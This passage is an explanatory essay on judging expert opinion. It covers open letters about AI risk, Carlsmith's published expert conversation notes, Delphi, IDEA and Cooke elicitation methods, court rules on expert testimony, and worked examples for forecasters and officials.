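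The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose that 100 people each estimate a date with a typical error of 15 years, that their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and that a famous researcher's typical error is 10 years. Anyone who copies the researcher becomes more accurate. But the average of the 100 original estimates would typically be off by only about 7 years, and if all 100 people copy the researcher, their average is just the researcher's estimate. So deferring is good advice for someone who has to make a decision next week, but bad advice for someone whose opinion is going into a survey or a group forecast. A person in both situations can keep two numbers, their own estimate for the survey and the researcher's for the decision.

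Another commenter on Clarke's post complained of "anti-deference", or rejecting experts because they contradict the community's main story. The commenter suggested that if the critic Gary Marcus says current methods can't lead to human-level AI, people may become *more* confident that it is close. The commenter also listed fields that the community tends to ignore, including cognitive science, software engineering, the history of technology and intellectual property law.

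Marcus is a poor example in hindsight, given how his dismissal of Schmidt's forecast about mathematics turned out. The complaint about fields is stronger. An outsider's errors are less likely to match the community's, so a reasonably informed outsider is worth more than another insider. Historians of technology know how slowly organisations have adopted new tools, and forecasts of AI adoption have tended to be too high. But an outsider's independence doesn't help if they know nothing about the question, and someone who tried a chatbot once and disliked it knows very little.

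### What a signature shows

Open letters show agreement in its simplest form, as a list of names under a text. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published a letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 50,000 people signed within two months. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They e-mailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories.

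Almost none of the signatories who replied had much hope of a pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. They shared a belief that AI was developing too fast and a wish to make developers, regulators or the public pay attention. Those who replied may not be typical, but a reader who assumed that each signatory agreed with the whole letter would have been wrong about many of them.

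In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A signature on such a short statement is better evidence of what the signatory believes than a signature on a longer one, because there is less to disagree with. But someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%, so the signatures hardly help a reader choose between those estimates.

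The weight of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from employees of frontier AI companies, depends partly on who signed it and what they risked by signing. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it and that Anthropic's chief executive signed. Employees whose employer approves risk little by signing, and some may have followed their bosses, as the disciples in Goldman's example follow their guru. People at the same few companies also see the same internal results. Their errors about how soon AI will automate AI research are probably highly correlated, so on that question the 1,171 signatures may amount to only a handful of independent opinions. Those opinions could still be unusually good, because these people work with systems that outsiders can't test.

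The comments beneath the letter are more informative than the number of signatures. Seventy-six signatories, about one in 15, explained on *Pacing the Frontier* why they signed, and their reasons differ. Dawn Song of Meta cited her evaluations, in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that the pace of progress had repeatedly surprised her, however often she revised her predictions. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, a foreign national, was thinking about the liberties of the free world. Song's comment points to evidence that readers can look up, Chan's indicates that one insider has usually underestimated progress, and Ryan's is mainly about his values.

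News reports oversimplified the signatories' request as well as their reasons. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the US government to slow AI development, but the signatories had asked only for help building the tools to do so.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that does depend on the number of signers. He wanted to help establish "common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An engineer who privately wants the option to slow down may say nothing if she thinks her colleagues would object, and they may be silent for the same reason. A public list shows all of them at once that others agree. The thousandth name helps with this about as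 much as the hundredth, even if both people signed because a friend did. An official who wants to know whether staff at these companies would accept a scheme for pacing AI can learn a lot from the length of the list, though it doesn't show how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will automate research would learn little from the total and more from the comments.

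## Turning informal remarks into evidence others can check

An informal remark is easier for others to check if someone writes down the question the expert was answering and the reasons for the answer. Formal panels and courts examine expert claims much more thoroughly, but they take far more time and effort, whereas a written note takes about ten minutes and one e-mail.

### A note the expert has approved

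Suppose the forecaster catches the chemist again the next morning, asks a few more questions and sends him this (invented) note.

| What to record | The forecaster's note |
|---|---|
| The question, as she put it | Will AI-run laboratories find, by 2035, a catalyst that makes ammonia cheaply at room temperature? |
| His answer, in his words | "I doubt it. People have been after that for decades." |
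| What he took "AI-run" to mean | At first, a chatbot that suggests materials. After she explained, robots that also run the experiments |
| His confidence | 30% that they find a working catalyst if they can test a million materials a year, 10% if they can't. No opinion on cost |
| His experience | Nine years on ammonia catalysts, none with automated laboratories |
| Who else she asked | Two other chemists. One said "possible" and one wouldn't guess |
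| His approval | He read the note and changed "working catalyst" to "catalyst that still works after a month" |

An official who reads this can't conclude that chemists call the idea impossible. The last row is the most useful, because a misunderstanding that neither person noticed in the queue often becomes obvious in writing. Approval also lets an expert tone down an answer that was right the first time, so the original wording should stay next to the correction.

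Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is a well-documented example of this practice. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to work out how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts. With the experts' approval, Open Philanthropy published its summaries of many of the conversations, and Carlsmith's endnotes cite them for individual claims.

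Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* shows the format: the participants, the date, the compiler of the notes and a summary. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* covers several conversations and e-mails, and mentions that Larson read a draft of the report. Both are summaries, so they don't preserve the experts' exact words.

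The experts disagreed about how detailed a model of a single brain cell has to be. Anthony Zador thought that a very simple model, in which the cell adds up its inputs and fires past a threshold, captures what matters. Larson, who worked on simulating a worm with 302 neurons, thought the question was undecided and that an estimate should therefore assume the worst case. Carlsmith noticed that the experts started from different defaults. Some trust a simple model until it fails, while others assume that every biological detail matters until someone shows otherwise. He didn't tally or average their opinions.

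He also distinguished the models neuroscientists use from the models they believe are good enough. Most work with fairly simple models, partly because detailed ones are hard to run and to fit to data. A neuroscientist can use simple models and still believe that only a complicated one would reproduce what the brain does, so the popularity of simple models is only indirect evidence that they are good enough.

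Carlsmith then estimated how much computation each view implies for determining when the cells fire. For the whole brain, this part takes about 10¹³ operations per second with the simplest units, about 10¹⁷ with a classic and much more detailed model, and about 10²¹ with an artificial network built to imitate one cell very precisely. Overall, he concluded that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10²¹. A reader who agrees with a different expert can look up the estimate for that expert's view.

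The notes also make single arguments traceable. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that a cell's input branches can't add much to the total computation, because they divide like a tree and a tree can't have more junctions than inputs. In Carlsmith's illustration, giving ten branches to a cell with 1,000 inputs raises the count from 1,010 operations to 1,120. Several experts liked the argument. An endnote names the one who didn't, Shaul Druckmann, and cites the notes of his conversation, so anyone who wants to challenge the argument knows where to begin. This matters beyond neuroscience because Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines drew on Carlsmith's analysis, so people who repeated her dates were relying indirectly on these conversations.

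Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* records a different kind of disagreement. Cao, a philosopher of neuroscience, doubted that there is one privileged description of what the brain computes. Someone who asked her only for a number would probably have missed that doubt.

Published notes can still come from a biased sample. Carlsmith warns that he spoke with people who were willing to talk, often recommended by other interviewees, and that this plausibly skewed his sample towards low estimates. Needing experts' approval for the notes also left some remarks unpublished. One endnote credits a point to an expert but says it was left out of the notes. Others cite non-public comments to support claims about what most computational neuroscientists think. Claims about what the field believes are therefore the hardest to check, and they are also the ones people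 most like to repeat.

### Asking a panel in rounds

Structured elicitation means collecting expert judgments with fixed questions, stated probabilities and a record. The best-known method is Delphi, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to a 1963 paper by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer. It goes like this:

1. Each expert answers the same written questions privately and gives reasons.
2. The organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
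3. The experts answer again and may change their minds. The organisers can repeat this step.
4. The organisers report the final answers, including how far apart they are.

Because nobody knows who said what, a famous person who answers first can't start a cascade.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them finished. For each of 24 risks, experts who claimed relevant knowledge divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Between rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers and the written reasons. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the panel gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance.

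The 21.5% is the estimated chance of a "catastrophe", which could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. Because the definition is published, a reader can see that it is wrong to retell the figure as a one-in-five chance of a million deaths. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse event, about 800 million deaths.

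Experts' written comments showed that the question about risk to the welfare of AI systems had failed, because they couldn't fit that risk into a scale built around harm to people. Saeri and colleagues therefore left it out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat the low ratings as a conclusion about the risk. The researchers also separated disagreements that evidence could settle, such as who is exposed to a risk, from disagreements about values, such as who ought to be responsible. Officials need to know which kind of disagreement they are looking at.

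The panel may lean towards worry because its members study AI risk, many chose to take part, and they rated only the risks they felt qualified to judge. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part.

### Adding a discussion

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) changes Delphi by letting the experts talk to one another. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes each step. Experts research the question and answer it alone. They then see one another's answers under code names, and a facilitator asks what could make the true figure much higher or lower. Finally, they answer privately again, and the organisers combine the second answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

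The wording of the questions matters as much as the rounds. To estimate a quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Asking for the extremes first stops people from drawing a narrow range around their best guess. The organisers then widen or narrow the ranges so that all have the same confidence level. Suppose an engineer expects an automated laboratory to test 400,000 materials a year, with limits of 200,000 and 800,000, and is 60% sure of that range. To convert it to 80%, the organisers multiply each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/60, which gives a range of roughly 130,000 to 930,000.

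In an example from the guide, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one person gave 0.5 or less, but the outlier's answer raised the average to 10.16. After a discussion, three people, including the outlier, changed their answers, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Taking the median would have removed most of the error without discussion, but nobody would have learned why the outlier was so far off.

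The evidence for IDEA is good by the standards of this subject. Its developers tested it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011, and found that discussion made answers more accurate. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found that pooled answers were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and that the second round improved both. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, the protocol has also helped groups predict which published findings other scientists will be able to repeat. Much of this evidence comes from people who helped design the method, though the tournament questions had indisputable answers.

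Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried IDEA on AI and cybercrime. They told security experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of building working malware without AI, then asked how that would change if the group had a model that could solve a given hacking puzzle. The experts spent 15 minutes on each of five increasingly difficult puzzles. They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with one that could solve the hardest puzzles.

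The researchers invited twenty people, and seven answered everything. They discarded two people's answers because conversations afterwards confirmed that the two had misread the question, even though they were specialists in a moderated workshop with the question in front of them. If they had given the same answers in casual conversation, those answers would have counted as evidence.

### Weighting experts by a test

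Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience, publications and colleagues' recommendations are very poor guides to who will answer well. The best guide is how someone did on closely related questions. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, built a method around this idea:

1. The organisers write test questions whose answers they know, or soon will, and the experts don't.
2. Each expert answers the test questions and the real ones, with ranges.
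3. The organisers score each expert on calibration (whether the truth falls inside the ranges as often as it should) and on how narrow the ranges are.
4. They combine the answers to the real questions, giving more weight to experts with better scores and none to those whose calibration is too poor.

If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 test questions, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true answer. An expert whose ranges contain only nine gets little or no weight, however eminent. An expert who captures all 20 by giving extremely wide ranges does badly on the other score, which penalizes wide ranges.

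Suppose three chemists put the probability of the ammonia claim at 5%, 15% and 60%. The plain average is about 27%. If their test results lead to weights of 60%, 40% and 0%, the weighted average is 9%.

In the intelligence agency's tournament, earlier performance on similar questions did identify the most valuable forecasters, which supports the basic assumption. The hard part is writing the test. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes a project on an oyster parasite that needed 15 test questions. Two international experts helped write them and so couldn't join the panel, and a small field may not have enough experts to set two aside.

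*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to AI models, treating each as an expert. Plain averaging did well when all the models were strong. Cooke's weights helped most when a model was reliable in one subject and poor in another, because its answers could be given weight in the first subject but not the second.

That finding suits hybrid questions, but it also shows a limit of the method. Superforecasters did best on the 2025 laboratory trial and worst on recent AI progress, so weights based on a test of one would have been wrong for the other. Nobody can write a test that is known to resemble a question about 2035.

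### Courts and the International AI Safety Report

In American federal courts, the hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating what someone said outside court to prove that it is true, so the official's note about chemists would be inadmissible. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show the judge that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony rests on enough facts and comes from reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

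Since it was amended in December 2023, Rule 702 has stated explicitly that the side calling an expert must show that each of the rule's requirements is "more likely than not" met. The drafters said that many judges had wrongly left these questions to juries.

Under Rule 703, a doctor may base an opinion on a nurse's notes if doctors reasonably do so, even if the notes are inadmissible. But lawyers can't normally use the doctor to put those notes before the jury. Similarly, the chemist could rely on a colleague's account of failed experiments, but the forecaster couldn't take the stand to report what a chemist had told her. The chemist's opinion of existing catalysts would probably pass Rule 702, but his opinion of robot laboratories in 2035 would probably fail for lack of facts.

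A forecaster can use the courts' four questions just as well on a podcast guest, but copying the courts outright would be a mistake. A judge keeps weak testimony out because jurors may overrate it and can't investigate for themselves. A forecaster who discards every weak remark loses information, since even a likelihood ratio of 0.75 should shift her estimate a little. Each side in a trial also picks its own experts, as partisans in AI debates do.

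The International AI Safety Report has a different purpose, which is to tell governments what is known and where experts differ. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, the independent writers control the content, and a panel nominated by governments comments on it. The January 2025 edition recorded broad agreement that the AI systems of the time couldn't pose a risk of people losing control, but disagreement about the next several years. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention.

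That is much better than "experts are divided", because an official can see that the last group would want action without expecting disaster. But the members of each camp aren't named or counted, so a reader can't tell whether a camp is three people or half the field. Carlsmith's notes are stronger on this point, because a reader can often look up which expert held which view.

### What a procedure can't supply

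Formal procedures are slow compared with the pace of AI development. That 2025 edition stopped taking in new research in early December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI published test results for its o3 model that were strong enough for Bengio to add a note about them. The team has since issued shorter updates between editions. In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues published the views their panel had formed by November 2025.

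Some researchers hope to save time by replacing the panel with language models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) compared simulated experts with nine human ones in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The two groups agreed well on probabilities, but the models predicted less total risk and were less uncertain. The gap in risk grew as the tasks got harder, and the humans also disagreed most on the hardest tasks. Models trained on much the same text probably share many mistakes, so a simulated panel of ten may be little more informative than a single simulated expert.

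A procedure can also make people guarded, and a code name does little to hide someone's identity in a small field. The forecaster can record remarks such as the chemist's doubts about another laboratory's measurements in a private entry in her notes, and tell readers that the entry exists.

No procedure can supply knowledge the experts lack. The biologists and superforecasters who thought AI was years from matching top virologists were wrong even though they were answering a careful, fixed question. More rounds would have helped only if someone on the panel knew better. Hemming and colleagues say that structured methods don't guarantee accuracy, and Murray, Quarks and their co-authors advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could point to any they thought were wrong.

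### A researcher told that an idea violates known biology

A machine learning researcher wants to spend six months on a model that designs an enzyme for making ammonia in the open air. Over lunch, a biologist tells her the idea violates known biology. She should ask which fact it violates, and whether that fact rules out every version of the idea or only the obvious one.

He might answer that oxygen destroys nitrogenase, the enzyme bacteria use to make ammonia, and any textbook would confirm it. But some soil bacteria make ammonia in air, partly by using up the oxygen before it reaches the enzyme. So his fact only rules out making ammonia in air with an unprotected enzyme.

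The question is worth asking even if he is probably right. Suppose the project would take six months, she gave it a 20% chance, and success would be worth five years of her ordinary work. It is then worth starting if its chance of success is above 10%. If the bare remark has a likelihood ratio of 3/8, it lowers her estimate to just under 9%, and she should drop the project. But suppose there is a one-in-four chance that his objection covers only the obvious version, which would put her back at 20%. The project's expected value would then be 12 months of work, a gain of six months over the time it takes. A one-in-four chance of that gain is worth a month and a half on average, and finding out would take one question and an afternoon in the library.

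A listener can act on an expert's informal remark that an idea won't work if the expert names a fact that she can confirm and that blocks a step every version of the idea needs. She can also act on it without an explanation if the expert has tried the idea and seen it fail, or if she only planned to spend an afternoon on it.

### A forecaster given a famous scientist's verdict

A Nobel-winning chemist tells an interviewer that AI will never find a decent ammonia catalyst. A forecaster has put the probability at 8% by breaking the question into parts. She can't call him, but she can find the recording and check its date, the question he was answering, and which part of her forecast he was talking about.

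If the chemist gave no reason, she has to guess how often eminent chemists say such things about claims that turn out true and about claims that turn out false. If they do so for 90% of true claims and 95% of false ones, her probability that the claim is true falls from 8% to 7.6%. If part of his remark was about robots, she should leave that part to the robotics engineer.

But if he gives a chemical reason, for example that materials that split nitrogen easily also hold on to the pieces too tightly, she should ask the catalyst chemist whether anyone knows a way round it and whether the chemist's 30% and 10% estimates already allowed for it. If the chemist cuts both to a third, her total drops below 3%, because that route to cheap ammonia needs a working catalyst.

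If her forecast is due tonight, a forecaster can make a small change based on the chemistry laureate's verdict alone, with a line saying why. A large change needs either a reason that holds up when a second chemist checks it or something the laureate has seen and she hasn't. She should also make a large change immediately if he owns a company that sells AI-run laboratories and still says they won't work.

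### An official briefed that "experts are not worried"

An official has to decide whether to spend $20 million a year on screening that would halve the chance of an accident costing $10 billion. The screening pays for itself if the yearly chance of the accident is above 0.4%, or one in 250, because half of 0.4% of $10 billion is $20 million. So the official should ask the briefer whether the experts would put the chance below one in 250.

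Hearing that experts are "not worried" doesn't tell an official whether the chance of harm is high enough to justify the screening. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance expects nothing to happen and may sincerely say they aren't worried, yet at 1% the screening is well worth its cost. The official should also ask who the experts were, what they were asked and when, how many others the briefer approached, and what the most worried of them said. A briefing that experts *are* worried deserves the same questions, since people can worry a great deal about a chance of one in 10,000.

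The briefing is enough to act on if the briefer can name people who know each part of the problem, if those people answered the official's question, and if even the most pessimistic of them put the chance of an accident well below 0.4%. Sometimes the official needs no experts. If the screening cost $6 billion a year, for example, it wouldn't be worth buying even if the accident were certain. If the decision can't wait and the briefer asked only two colleagues over lunch, the official could fund one year of screening and use the time to ask a panel whether the chance is above 0.4%.
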